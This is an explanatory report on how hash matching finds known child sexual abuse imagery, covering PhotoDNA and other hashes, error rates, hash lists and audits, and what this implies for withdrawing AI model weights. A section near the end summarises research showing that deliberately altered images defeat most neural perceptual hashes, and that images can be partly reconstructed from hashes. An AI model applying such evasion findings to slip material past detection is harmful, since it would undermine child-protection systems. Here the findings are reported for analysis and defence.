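# Hash matching against child sexual abuse imagery, and whether it could work against AI model weights

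## What the system is and what it is meant to do

Hash matching recognises copies of a file that someone has already identified. A computer reduces each file to a short code, called a hash, and compares the codes instead of the files. Since 2009, technology companies, charities and police forces have used this method to build a shared system for finding and removing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which is images and videos that record the sexual abuse of a child. The system covers known material, meaning files that reviewers have confirmed as CSAM and whose hashes are on a list. It is probably the strongest coordinated effort anywhere to take particular files out of circulation, so it is relevant to whether anyone could withdraw an AI model after its release. A model's weights, the numbers set during training, are also stored in ordinary files, and once a developer publishes them, anyone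 can download and copy them.

### From a found file to a police report

The process begins when someone finds a file. Often this is a member of the public, who reports a web address to a hotline, but it can also be a company moderator or a police officer searching a seized computer. The two most relevant hotlines here are the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity. Both belong to INHOPE, an international network of hotlines.

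Analysts then look at the file and judge whether it is illegal under national law. Kuo and Raidma (2024), in *Global CSAM Legislative Overview*, a survey for INHOPE, found that hotline staff may do this themselves in 41 of the 49 member countries it covered. In the other eight, they must pass the report to the police for assessment. INHOPE's hotlines handled 785,322 reports in 2023 and classified 69% of them as illegal, so a list built from unreviewed reports would have included a lot of material that was not illegal.

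Once an analyst confirms that a file is abuse imagery, the copy that prompted the report must be removed. In 27 of the 49 countries, the hotline may send a removal notice to the company hosting it; in the other 22, the police handle removal. Each notice covers only one copy at one address. To catch later copies, an organisation such as NCMEC or the IWF computes the file's hash and adds it to a hash list, which providers (companies that store or carry users' files or messages) can use under contract.

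When a user uploads a photograph, the provider's software automatically computes its hash and looks for a match on the list. Hany Farid points out in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (2021) that the technique doesn't determine what happens after a match. The provider can block the file, send it to a human reviewer, report it, or apply another policy. According to *Understanding CSAM detection* (2026), an explainer from the Tech Coalition, the industry's child-safety body, companies remove the file, report it to an authority such as NCMEC, and may also act against the account. US law requires companies to report the material they find, but not to search for it. NCMEC receives these reports through its CyberTipline and passes them to police, who decide whether to investigate.

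Hash matching does not detect a file that nobody has yet reviewed and listed. The Tech Coalition states this limit and says companies may also use other tools, such as classifiers, which are programs that estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse.

### Two kinds of hash

A cryptographic hash comes from a file's exact bytes, and changing a single bit changes the whole code. Farid demonstrates this with the title of his own article. MD5, an old hash function still commonly used to match files, turns a text file containing only "An Overview of Perceptual Hashing" into a 32-character string that begins 7b2cc72c. Changing "An" to "an" produces a string that begins 6df033f2, and nobody could tell from the two codes that the texts are almost the same. Two files that share a code are almost certainly identical, so false positives (innocent files that the system flags) are very rare. The problem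 is false negatives (listed files that the system misses), because software routinely resizes and resaves photographs, and each new version has a new code.

A perceptual hash comes from how an image looks. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), written by the British communications regulator, works through a toy version:

1. Turn the photograph grey and shrink it.
2. Cut it into a grid of five squares by five.
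3. Average the brightness of each square.
4. Write 1 or 0 for each square, depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average of all of them.

The code for Ofcom's sample photograph is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. Saving the photograph in another format would barely change the averages behind it, so the new code would be the same or differ by a digit or two. Software can count the differing digits and treat two images as the same if the count is within a chosen limit, called the match threshold.

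This tolerance lets the system catch altered copies, but it can still miss some, and it can wrongly match unrelated images that happen to have similar codes. The system does not understand what a picture shows. In Ofcom's illustration, two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not match, while two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may.

### Where PhotoDNA came from

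YouTube deployed perceptual matching in 2007 to find copies of films and music that infringed copyright. Farid recounts that the leading technology companies still had nothing similar for CSAM in 2008. According to a post by Thorn, an American non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse, NCMEC offered companies hashes that they could volunteer to check against images uploaded by users. These were MD5 and SHA-1 hashes, which could find only exact duplicates. The International Centre for Missing & Exploited Children (ICMEC) explains that two images could look identical to a viewer, yet their hashes would provide no way to connect them.

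In 2008 Farid, then at Dartmouth College, began working with Microsoft on PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash designed to survive such changes. Reports often credit Farid as its inventor, but in the SafeToNet Foundation's *Safeguarding Podcast* (2021) he corrected his interviewer and described a group effort with engineers and lawyers. In December 2009 Microsoft announced that it was donating the technology to NCMEC (Microsoft, 2009), and it used PhotoDNA on its own Bing search engine and SkyDrive storage service. The programme at first targeted only the worst of the images known to NCMEC, according to *500 million friends against child exploitation*, a later Microsoft post about Facebook joining. Farid's article dates Facebook's adoption to 2010, Twitter's to 2011 and Google's to 2016.

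### Why agreement came more easily here

Most attempts to suppress a file run into somebody with a right to keep it. In this case the law of most countries gives nobody that right, outside the handful of bodies that handle the material in order to fight it. ICMEC has tracked national legislation since 2006, and the 10th edition of its survey, ICMEC's *Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023), tests each country on five points:

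- whether it has a law specifically on CSAM
- whether it defines the term
- whether it covers offences committed with technology
- whether it makes knowing possession a crime even without any intent to distribute
- whether it obliges internet companies to report what they suspect

ICMEC found that 138 of 196 countries meet at least four of its five legal criteria, 48 have weaker laws, and 10 have no specific law.

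At most 158 countries, about four in five, criminalise simple possession. The survey's published summary does not give a total for this offence, but 28 of the 48 countries with weaker laws lack it, as do the 10 with no law, which makes at least 38 without it. The number that criminalise possession may be slightly lower than 158, because a country can meet four criteria and still miss this one. Such cases seem to be rare, since the same sum on the previous edition's figures gives at least 54 countries without the offence, and the explicit count in ICMEC (2019) was 56, against 140 that had it. Possession is therefore a crime in most countries, but in some forty, merely keeping the files may be legal.

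Because possessing this imagery is a crime, nobody can openly run an archive or mirror site of it, and a provider that learns it is storing a listed file has a strong reason to remove it. Ofcom notes that outsiders can hardly check a hash list, because looking at the underlying files would itself be illegal.

There is also no lawful public use of CSAM to weigh against removal, so a match with a confirmed file nearly settles whether to remove it. With copyright, the decision depends on who uploaded the file and on what terms. YouTube's matching system, for example, lets the owner of a film choose between blocking a copy and earning money from it. Terrorist material is harder still to judge. Ofcom observes that no single definition of terrorism has worldwide recognition, and a video of an attack may also be evidence or news. Farid himself wants reports of human rights violations to stay online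 permanently. The shared hash databases that institutions have built reflect these differences. In 2022 Ofcom knew of several for CSAM, one for terrorist content, one for intimate images shared without consent, and none for things like fraudulent advertisements.

Rival companies have cooperated more than they usually do. NCMEC's *Minimum Child Safety Measures for Online Platforms* lists tools that Microsoft and Google make available to other organisations, and others that Meta has released as open source. But in an essay for the 5Rights Foundation, Farid writes that the industry did nothing for more than five years, and that the obstacle was never technical but "simply an issue of will". He suspects that companies feared that if they proved they could remove one kind of content efficiently, they would have no excuse for leaving the rest. Farid is a party to this dispute, and this is his own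 reading of their motives. Still, the delay suggests that revulsion alone did not produce the system. Companies also seem to have needed a working tool that was free and limited to the least defensible files. Some companies still stay out, and NCMEC points to Apple, which developed its own matching tool but dropped plans to deploy it after critics objected.

Even governments that are divided on most other issues agree on the aim. Kuo and Raidma's list of INHOPE hotlines in 2024 includes both a Russian and a Ukrainian member. Governments agree less about borderline material, such as drawings, computer-generated images or written descriptions, which may be illegal in one member country and lawful in another. They can also disagree sharply about means. Under European privacy law, messaging services need a special exemption to scan voluntarily. That exemption lapsed, and the EU restored it only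 in July 2026, as a temporary measure that runs until 3 April 2028, according to IWF's *EU Failure on Child Safety* (2026).

### Three goals and the evidence for each

The system could be meant to stop known files from reappearing on a particular service, to lead police to offenders and children in danger, or to eliminate a file entirely. People who call it a success or a failure often have different goals in mind, and evidence about one goal can be useless for judging another.

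How well a service stops re-uploads can be judged separately for each service. The best measure would be the share of listed files that it catches before anyone sees them. Facebook's figures for the video of the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the killer broadcast live, illustrate this kind of measure. Farid reports that the company removed 1.5 million copies in 24 hours, 1.2 million of them at upload. That is 80% of the copies removed, but neither number includes copies that Facebook never recognised, so the real rate was lower by an unknown amount.

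An outside test gives better evidence. In 2018 the Counter Extremism Project, a campaign group, used hashes of 229 Islamic State videos that already counted as violations of YouTube's rules to search the site for twelve weeks. It found 1,348 uploads of those videos, with 163,391 views in total. Few outsiders could lawfully run the same test with CSAM. Instead, the public mostly gets the number of reports that companies file. The Tech Coalition concedes that this number can rise because of better detection, wider use of hashing or fuller reporting, and that the threat itself also changes.

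Evidence that the system helps find offenders and victims has to come from what happens after a report: investigations that began with a match, convictions, and above all children whom police identified and protected as a result. A provider that silently blocked every listed file would have a perfect record on re-uploads but give the police nothing. Although a listed file records abuse that someone has already discovered, matching it can still protect children by leading police to the uploader. Ofcom cites research showing an overlap between people who share such files and people who abuse children directly, so a match on an old image can expose abuse that is still going on. Counts of matches cannot be used to tell how often this happens.

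Eliminating every copy of a file is far harder than limiting its spread, and the system's founders did not promise it. When Microsoft announced its donation of the technology, NCMEC's president, Ernie Allen, said it would "help limit the availability of the pictures" and help prevent their further distribution. Having fewer copies in fewer places reduces harm even if some survive because, as another Thorn post explains, the children in these images are harmed again each time someone distributes them. Limiting the spread of AI model weights would help less, because a single surviving copy can do everything the original could.

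This last goal would be met if a listed file stopped appearing in hotline reports, on seized devices and on services that do not scan, and stayed absent for years. No provider can observe that from its own logs. The broadest public figures suggest the opposite trend. INHOPE's *Annual Report* for 2025 gives 3,235,179 confirmed illegal records, more than four times the 737,780 of the year before, and traces suspected material to hosts in 84 countries. However, those records are web addresses, so one image at a hundred addresses counts a hundred times, and they cover both new and old files. To learn whether a given file is disappearing, someone would have to search for the same hashes year after year, including in places that no provider scans.

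## How an image is fingerprinted and matched

PhotoDNA works on the same principle as Ofcom's toy hash, but it records where the brightness of a picture changes rather than how bright each part is. Microsoft has never published the full algorithm. Outsiders know it from short descriptions by Farid, a Microsoft presentation, and leaked software that computes the hash without showing the steps. Steinebach pieced together the most likely procedure from the public information in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (2024).

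### From a photograph to 144 numbers

Steinebach, who works on media forensics at the Fraunhofer SIT institute in Germany, assumes that the software does the following:

1. Turn the photograph grey and shrink it to 26 by 26 pixels, whatever its original size.
2. Divide this small picture into 36 cells, six across and six down. Each cell is six pixels square and overlaps its neighbours by two pixels.
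3. Within each cell, measure how the brightness changes from pixel to pixel. Add up the changes separately for four directions: brighter or darker going across, and brighter or darker going down.
4. Write each of the four totals as a number from 0 to 255, where 255 also stands for anything higher.

The hash therefore has 36 × 4 = 144 numbers. Each takes one byte, so the hash is 144 bytes, or 1,152 bits, whatever the size of the photograph.

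Resizing or recompressing a photograph hardly affects its hash, because the first step leaves only 676 pixels. The hash is also based on changes in brightness, most of which stay the same when the whole picture is made lighter. Steinebach tested this by hashing some simple drawings. When he swapped the light and dark parts of one drawing, the high numbers in its hash moved to the position for the opposite direction. A lighter version of the drawing had exactly the same hash as the original, perhaps because PhotoDNA evens out the contrast, or because the edges in both versions were strong enough to reach the cap of 255.

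### The distance between two hashes

To compare two photographs, software measures how far apart their hashes are. The most common measure is Euclidean distance, which extends Pythagoras's theorem from two dimensions to 144:

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₄₄ − y₁₄₄)²]

Here x₁ is the first number in one hash, y₁ is the first number in the other, and so on. If the two hashes had only three numbers each, say (10, 40, 0) and (13, 36, 12), the differences would be 3, 4 and 12, and the distance would be √(9 + 16 + 144) = 13. With 144 numbers, the largest possible distance is 3,060.

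Microsoft has not disclosed PhotoDNA's match threshold or distance formula, but researchers often test thresholds of 150 and 175. Two hashes are 150 apart if, for example, each of their 144 numbers differs by 12.5, and 175 apart if each differs by about 14.6. Both thresholds therefore allow small differences across the whole picture.

Raising the threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures. No setting removes both kinds of error, and this is true of any fingerprint that tolerates changes, including those for AI model weights. Steinebach considers 150 to 175 a good compromise for his test images, but says a service checking billions of pictures a day against a large list may need a lower threshold.

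### PDQ, NeuralHash and video

Meta released its own perceptual hash, PDQ, as open-source software in 2019. Ofcom places it in a family of hashes that treat a picture as a mixture of wave patterns, from broad patches of light and shade down to fine texture. Meta developed PDQ from an older function, pHash, which shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 pixels and calculates how strongly each pattern is present. For each of the 64 broadest patterns, pHash writes 1 or 0 depending on whether the pattern's strength is above or below the average. PDQ produces 256 bits, and software compares two PDQ hashes by counting the bits that differ, as with Ofcom's toy hash. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, because pictures with few features, such as those with a large area of plain background, are more likely to match something unrelated.

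NeuralHash, from Apple's abandoned 2021 plan to check photographs on users' devices, produces a fingerprint of only 96 bits. A neural network first turns the picture into a list of numbers. A fixed formula then treats the list as a point in space and sets each bit according to which side of a dividing plane the point falls on. The network learned from examples which features to measure, whereas engineers chose them for PhotoDNA and PDQ.

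Video matching mostly builds on image matching. PhotoDNA for Video, which Microsoft released in 2018, picks out individual frames and computes a PhotoDNA hash for each. Meta's TMK+PDQF computes a version of PDQ that keeps decimal numbers instead of rounding them to bits, then combines the results into a hash of the video. YouTube's engineers built a separate tool, CSAI Match, in 2014, and Google offers it to other companies and charities as an online service. The independent error figures below are all for still images, so they don't measure how reliable the video tools are.

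### How well a match survives ordinary edits

Steinebach tested PhotoDNA on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders, a demanding set because similar poses make many of the pictures look alike. He saved copies at several levels of JPEG compression and in three other sizes. PhotoDNA matched between 98.65% and 98.8% of these copies to their originals at a threshold of 150, and 99.55% at a threshold of 175.

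He also measured the distances for 40,000 everyday photographs. His counts add up to 98.3% of the heavily compressed copies being within 150 of the original and 99.2% being within 175. One of the targets set for PhotoDNA in 2008 was to recognise 99% of copies, which it meets for these copies with a threshold of 175 but not with 150.

Some other common edits moved the hash much further, and at the most severe level Steinebach tested, PhotoDNA recognised none of the copies at either threshold. He concludes that PhotoDNA is a solid hash but less robust than public discussion sometimes suggests. These results may be partly out of date, since Microsoft announced an update in June 2023 that deals with some edits the older version handled badly.

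### What "one in 50 billion" counts

Steinebach's figures describe missed copies. The best-known claim about PhotoDNA is about false matches, and it goes back to four requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid drew up in 2008. The technology had to:

- analyse an image in under two milliseconds
- misclassify an image as CSAM no more than once in 50 billion
- correctly classify CSAM at least 99% of the time
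- avoid extracting or sharing any identifiable image content

In the SafeToNet Foundation's podcast, Farid agreed with his interviewer that these terms were "set up to fail". He said that meeting any one of them would have been impossible with the technology of the time, and still would be today. He thought the group was working on the wrong problem. Ernie Allen of NCMEC then mentioned that his organisation already held millions of images that people had identified as abuse. Recognising those images again is much easier than judging whether a new one shows abuse.

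This change of task made "one in 50 billion" ambiguous, because it could mean one error per 50 billion pictures or one per 50 billion comparisons. A program that judges each picture on its own makes one decision per picture, but a matching program compares each picture with every hash on a list. If the list has ten million hashes, the program has ten million chances to make a mistake on each picture, so one error per 50 billion pictures is a standard ten million times stricter than one per 50 billion comparisons.

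In a 2023 report, the European Commission presented this target as PhotoDNA's actual performance, giving a false-positive rate of no more than 1 in 50 billion, "based on testing". In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, two cryptographers at KU Leuven in Belgium, traced this estimate to Farid's 2019 testimony to the US Congress, which does not explain how he arrived at it. They knew of no rigorous independent test confirming the figure.

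ICMEC gives another figure, 1 in 10 billion. Steinebach cites an NCMEC claim of less than 1 in 1 trillion, which is at least a hundred times lower, but he suspects that it mixes measurement with mathematical assumptions.

Steinebach found no false matches at thresholds of 150 or 175, but his tests were too small to check any of these claims. He compared all 2,000 cheerleader photographs with each other, which gives about 2 million pairs, and 600 photographs with a collection of 160,000, which gives another 96 million. An error rate far above one in 50 billion could easily produce no false matches in 98 million comparisons.

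### The test on 202,599 faces

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel ran a much larger test, which they presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. They hashed 202,599 photographs of celebrities from CelebA, a public research collection, and compared every photograph with every other, about 20.5 billion pairs in all. They then looked at the matching pairs to judge whether the pictures really were alike.

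They found one false match at a threshold of 150 and 32 at a threshold of 175. Dividing these counts by the number of pairs gives the error rate per comparison. Suppose a provider checks each uploaded photograph against a list of 12.1 million hashes, which is between two figures Steinebach mentions, 300,000 images and 29 million hashes of various kinds. The chance of a false match for each photograph is then roughly 12.1 million times the chance for a single comparison.

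| | Threshold 150 | Threshold 175 | 2008 requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches among 20.5 billion pairs | 1 | 32 | – |
| False matches per comparison | 1 in 20.5 billion | 1 in 640 million | 1 in 50 billion, if counted this way |
| Chance that an unrelated face photograph matches something on the list | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 53 | 1 in 50 billion, if counted this way |
| Similar pairs missed | 24.1% | 17.8% | at most 1% |

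Counted per comparison, PhotoDNA at 150 comes close to meeting the limit of one false match in 50 billion. Its measured rate is about two and a half times that limit, but this is based on a single false match. A hash whose true rate was exactly at the limit would produce at least one false match in about a third of tests this size, so the result can't show that PhotoDNA fails at 150. At 175 the rate is nearly 80 times the limit, based on 32 false matches, which is too many to plausibly be due to chance.

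PhotoDNA's calculated rate of false matches per photograph is about 30 million times the limit at a threshold of 150, and over 900 million times the limit at 175. Even a hash that exactly met the limit for each comparison would wrongly match about 1 in 4,100 photographs against this list.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel count errors per image and conclude that PhotoDNA does not meet the requirement. The requirement's wording supports their reading, since it limits how often the technology may misclassify "an image". The rate per image also matters most to users, who want to know how likely an innocent photograph is to be flagged. But anyone who quotes this rate also has to give the length of the hash list, because a longer list makes false matches more likely even with the same hash function.

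### Why faces are hard, and what the test leaves out

The same researchers also tested photographs without people in them and found no false matches with either PhotoDNA or NeuralHash. Their explanation is that hashes of faces fall within a small part of the possible range, because portraits have much the same layout, with a head in the middle and little else. In NeuralHash, each of the 96 bits should be 1 about half the time. For pictures without people, every bit was 1 between 35% and 65% of the time. For faces, 30 of the bits fell outside that range, and many bits tended to change together.

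If all 96-bit codes were equally likely, someone would have to hash about 280 trillion pictures, on average, before two unrelated ones shared a code. With ordinary face photographs, the first such pair appeared after about 70,000. The whole set contained 12 false matches, and a heavily blurred version of it contained 270. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that NeuralHash is as prone to false matches on ordinary face photographs as an ideal hash of about 31 bits. For PhotoDNA, despite its 1,152 bits, the equivalent is about 34 bits at a threshold of 150 and 29 bits at 175.

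Apple reproduced these results for NeuralHash. In 2021, it had promised that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be less than one in a trillion per year. The results don't directly contradict that promise, because Apple's figure was for whole accounts. According to public talks by its engineers, an account needed around 30 matches before anyone would review it. One in a trillion accounts, one in 50 billion photographs and one in 50 billion comparisons are three different standards, so comparing the numbers alone is misleading.

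The main weakness of the celebrity test is that nobody can tell how closely its pictures resemble those on a real hash list. CelebA mostly shows faces from the front, with little variety in setting, and more than 70% of the pictures are of white people. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel asked organisations with access to CSAM for help with a realistic test, but none had agreed by the time they submitted their work. They accept that error rates on real material may be somewhat lower. The figure of 1 in 1,700 is also close to a worst case, because it assumes that both the uploaded photograph and everything on the list look like celebrity portraits.

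Microsoft's figures suggest that this rate can't apply to uploads in general. According to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), the company processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified about 26,000 as CSAM. If 1 in 1,700 of those items had matched by mistake, Microsoft would have had more than 5 million false matches to review, or about 200 for every item it identified, which seems unlikely. This is only a rough check, because the company doesn't publish how many matches its reviewers reject, many of the items may not have been photographs, and Microsoft may use a stricter threshold.

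The figures for missed pairs also need careful reading. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel identified 4,629 pictures in the collection that they thought should match another. PhotoDNA produced 3,506 correct matches at a threshold of 150 and 3,800 at 175. The researchers report these as miss rates of 24.1% and 17.8%, though their counts give 24.3% and 17.9%. But the 4,629 pictures include separate photographs of the same person in very similar poses, which a system for finding known files doesn't necessarily have to match.

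Steinebach treated this kind of match as a potential error. Among the closest pairs in his larger collection, he found photographs taken moments apart, and he noted that such series can cause collisions. A PhotoDNA match between two shots from one series may therefore be a false positive in Steinebach's test but a success in the celebrity test. For CSAM, either classification can be defended, because a second photograph from a known series is likely to show abuse as well, but no analyst has confirmed that it does.

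This difference probably explains much of why PhotoDNA missed 1% to 2% of copies in Steinebach's test of compression and resizing but 18% to 24% of pairs in the celebrity test. The lower range is the better guide for copies that software has only resized or compressed, while the higher range is closer to the miss rate for pictures that merely look the same to a person. Neither range shows what share of listed files a real service misses, because that also depends on which edits users make.

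The researchers report that NeuralHash gave different codes to 64.7% of similar pairs among the ordinary face photographs. They counted only identical codes as matches, but Apple's published design also allowed for near matches. Accepting near matches would have reduced the misses and increased the false positives.

### Errors after people have checked

Human review can stop a false match from leading to an accusation. Providers in the EU had to publish error figures for their scanning of private messages, and these give some evidence of how well matching works in practice.

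Meta's *Processing under EU Regulation 2021/1232* (2025) covers unencrypted chats on Messenger and Instagram involving EU users. In 2024, Meta acted on about 1.5 million images and videos that its matching software had detected. Users appealed about 76,900 of these decisions, and Meta restored about 1,800 items, or 0.12% of the 1.5 million. This percentage is the figure that critics and defenders of scanning are most likely to encounter.

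This figure is the share of decisions that Meta reversed, so it leaves out mistakes that nobody appealed. Users appealed about 5% of the decisions, and Meta reversed about 2.3% of those. If the other decisions were wrong equally often, the overall error rate would also be about 2.3%, although people with innocent pictures are presumably more likely to appeal. Meta says that reviewers also audit a sample of matches every day and that an alert system flags large clusters for review.

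Meta's 0.12% is the share of flagged items that it later restored. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe that figure as in line with their own estimates, but they estimated the share of all photographs that would match something unrelated. A service could wrongly flag only one innocent picture in a million and still have a high error rate among its matches if genuine CSAM were rare enough there.

Google's method is more informative because it counts the flagged items that human reviewers did not confirm as CSAM, whether or not anyone appealed. According to the European Commission, reviewers rejected 10 of 1,834 hash matches in 2024 (0.54%) and 18 of 1,576 in 2023 (1.14%). Meta's rate for 2023, measured by reversals, was 0.32%. Microsoft said it had too little data to calculate a rate. The Commission warns that the providers' figures may not be comparable.

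In these reports, roughly one match in a hundred, or fewer, turned out to be wrong. That seems manageable for an organisation that can afford reviewers, but the people affected may lose access to an account while they wait for a correction. The reports also give no measured rate for missed files, which a provider can't count because it never noticed them.

### Deliberate changes and what a hash reveals

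The tests so far used ordinary pictures and accidental errors, but researchers have also tested pictures deliberately changed to affect their hashes. Most of the newer hashes are fragile against such changes. *Double Down on Defense* (Sun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested eight perceptual hashes that use neural networks. Deliberate changes prevented a match 98.6% of the time when the attacker knew exactly how the system worked, and 20.6% of the time when the attacker did not.

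They then added a defence that reduced these averages to 11.8% and 1.3%. It guarantees that changes below a small fixed size cannot prevent a match, but the guarantee does not cover edits such as cropping or compression. The defence also made some of the hashes worse at recognising images after ordinary edits.

The improvement would probably be smaller for CSAM. Part of the defence alters each picture slightly before publication so that later copies are easier to recognise. This could help a photographer or a news agency, but it comes too late for abuse images already circulating. The other part makes many comparisons with small random variations and uses the majority result. This doesn't require the publisher's cooperation, but it does require a reference image to vary, and most providers receive only hashes.

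Replacing an old hash function is difficult for a similar reason. Ofcom says that nobody knows how to convert a list of hashes from one function to another. Someone has to compute the new hashes from the original images, which only a few organisations may lawfully keep. A better function could therefore exist for years before the lists were recomputed with it.

Keeping the function secret offers some protection against deliberate changes, but it prevents outsiders from finding faults. Ofcom describes this as a conundrum, because public scrutiny could reduce accidental errors and make people more willing to accept the technology. PhotoDNA now has some of the disadvantages of both approaches, because Microsoft has not published the algorithm but leaked software lets anyone compute the hashes.

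The last of the 2008 requirements was that the technology should not share identifiable image content. Later experiments cast doubt on early descriptions of perceptual hashes as irreversible, and on a study that argued machine learning could not recover the original pictures from PhotoDNA hashes. Ofcom reports that researchers have used hashes to produce pictures that visibly resemble the originals, although they could not recover the original file in full. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel cite partial recovery from PhotoDNA hashes, and work by Hawkes and colleagues on recovering images from the hashes in tools for removing intimate images shared without consent. They also cite an experiment in which researchers used NeuralHash codes to guess a picture's category and were right up to 52% of the time for some categories.

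Steinebach asks whether the recovery software relies more on the hash or on the pictures it was trained on, and the answer is uncertain. A program trained on many portraits can produce a plausible face from very little information, and that face may not look like the person in the original. But even a partial resemblance could harm a victim of abuse, so organisations have good reason to restrict access to their hash lists.

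Privacy and accuracy also conflict. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel suggest that longer hashes might reduce false matches if designers use the extra bits well. But a longer hash contains more information about the picture, which could make the picture easier to recover from the hash. No one yet knows whether a hash can be designed to make few errors on faces and also reveal little about them.

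## How files get onto the shared lists

The system's accuracy depends on who adds entries to the list and how they check them, as well as on the hash function. Even a perfect hash function would flag an innocent picture if someone had added its hash by mistake. Unrelated pictures match by chance only occasionally, but a mistaken entry would cause a match every time anyone uploaded that picture to any service using the list.

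### From a report to NCMEC's list

Most files reach NCMEC in reports from companies. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, they then go through these steps:

1. Software compares the file's hash with those of files that analysts have already labelled. It recognises repeats automatically, so staff have to view fewer of them.
2. If the file is new, an analyst looks at it and labels it with the type of content, the children's estimated age range and other details that help police decide which reports are most urgent.
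3. Analysts review the file at least three times in all to confirm that it is CSAM.
4. NCMEC adds the hash to its list, which it shares with companies that have chosen to use it.

By the end of 2025 NCMEC had labelled more than 77.1 million files, 14.6 million of them that year, and was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 providers. Analysts label suspected files to help police sort reports, but a hash goes on the list only after the reviews in step 3. Just over 300 companies filed reports with NCMEC in 2025, about four times as many as use its list, though some of those that don't use it may use another organisation's list.

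Companies also supply hashes. Google may hash new material it finds, and by early 2025 it had contributed about 2.6 million hashes to NCMEC's database. Sony's games business instead leaves the hashing to NCMEC, according to the Tech Coalition's *An Update on Voluntary Detection of CSAM*. Video hashes are harder to share because companies use different formats. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes a project that the industry body began with NCMEC, Meta and Google in March 2022 to address this.

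### The other lists

Tech Coalition members use NCMEC's and the IWF's lists most. Other lists mainly serve police or people trying to remove pictures of themselves.

| List | Who runs it | What goes on it | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCMEC hash list | NCMEC | Files that analysts have confirmed as CSAM in at least three reviews | Companies that choose to |
| IWF Hash List | IWF | Files that its assessors judge criminal under UK law | Mainly companies that pay for membership |
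| Project Arachnid | Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity | Files that the centre and partner hotlines have confirmed | The centre's own web crawler, which looks for copies so that it can send removal notices, and some companies |
| International Child Sexual Exploitation database | Interpol | Material from police investigations | Police forces worldwide |
| Project VIC | A US-based non-profit | Hashes that investigators pool | Police examining seized devices |
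| Child Abuse Image Database (CAID) | UK Home Office | Material from British police investigations | British police |
| Take It Down | NCMEC | Hashes of sexual images that people submit because they were under 18 when the images were taken | Platforms that choose to take part |

The IWF's list held 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, according to its *All-time hash data*. During the year, 54 members subscribed to the list. The charity has more than 200 members, whose fees depend on their size and industry. It also offers a tool called Image Intercept to non-member organisations.

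Adding the lists together could count the same picture more than once. IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery* describes an agreement that makes the charity's PhotoDNA hashes also available through NCMEC's platform. One picture can also have several entries, because each altered copy has its own cryptographic hash.

The lists for companies and those for police also draw on each other. IWF hashes go into CAID, and IWF assessors grade material from CAID before adding it to their own list. An analyst often can't tell from a picture whether someone is 17 or 19, and the IWF must be certain that the person is under 18 before it asks for a page to come down. If police have already identified the victim, their information can settle the question. In the United States, investigators can check seized files against NCMEC's data while they work on a case,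 according to Magnet Forensics, which sells the software for doing so. INHOPE's hotlines exchange suspected material through another database, ICCAM, which Interpol also uses, according to *A record number of two and a half million URLs*, from Hungary's media regulator, NMHH.

With Take It Down, nobody at NCMEC reviews the picture. Software computes the hash on the person's own device, and only the hash goes to NCMEC. People therefore don't have to show the picture to a stranger, but someone could submit the hash of an unrelated picture. This gives a platform less reason to trust a match with this list, and it would have to look at the uploaded file to find out whether the request was genuine. In 2025 people made more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos.

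### Who checks the entries

Outsiders can't lawfully look at the files behind a list, and they can't reliably tell from the hashes alone whether an entry is an abuse image or a political cartoon. A list of AI model weights would be easier to check, at least while people could lawfully possess the models on it. Anyone could download a listed model, compute its hash and confirm the entry.

NCMEC dealt with this problem by bringing auditors into its own offices. It chose Concentrix, a company that moderates content for other businesses. As Concentrix (2024) reported, nine moderators spent about eight weeks in late 2023 reviewing all 538,922 unique images and videos then on the list, each of them twice. They disputed only 59 entries, about one in 9,100:

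- 50 files that did not meet the US federal definition
- five cartoons or anime, which did not meet it either
- two damaged videos that would not play
- two files in which the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult

NCMEC told Concentrix that it had removed all 59 in less than five business days. Each company with a copy of the list would also have had to update that copy before the correction reached users.

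This was the first audit of any CSAM hash list, and it is good evidence that gross errors were rare. It was less independent than a regulator's inspection would have been. NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024) explains that Concentrix donated the work, worth $300,000, and used NCMEC's own review system and protocols. The moderators also knew that NCMEC had already classified every file as CSAM, which may have made them more likely to agree.

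An experiment with Dutch police reviewers shows how large this effect could be. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, asked two experts to classify 2,031 images and videos that a colleague had already reviewed. The experts agreed 89.4% of the time on the roughly half of the files where they could not see earlier votes, and 97.1% of the time on the rest, where they could. The two halves contained different files, which may explain part of the gap, but the researchers warn that reviewers may have been following earlier votes, so high agreement can hide uncertainty.

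The 10% disagreement in the first half doesn't show how many list entries are wrong, because a police officer had chosen the files to cover a range of ages and severity, and in normal work a disputed file stays off the list until enough reviewers agree. But the experiment suggests that Concentrix's 99.99% figure would have been more convincing if NCMEC had mixed in some files that were not on the list, without telling the moderators which.

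The audit also doesn't cover entries added after 2023. If the error rate it found applied to all 12.1 million hashes NCMEC now shares, about 1,300 would be wrong. This estimate is rough because one file can have several hashes, and newer entries may be more or less accurate than those the auditors saw.

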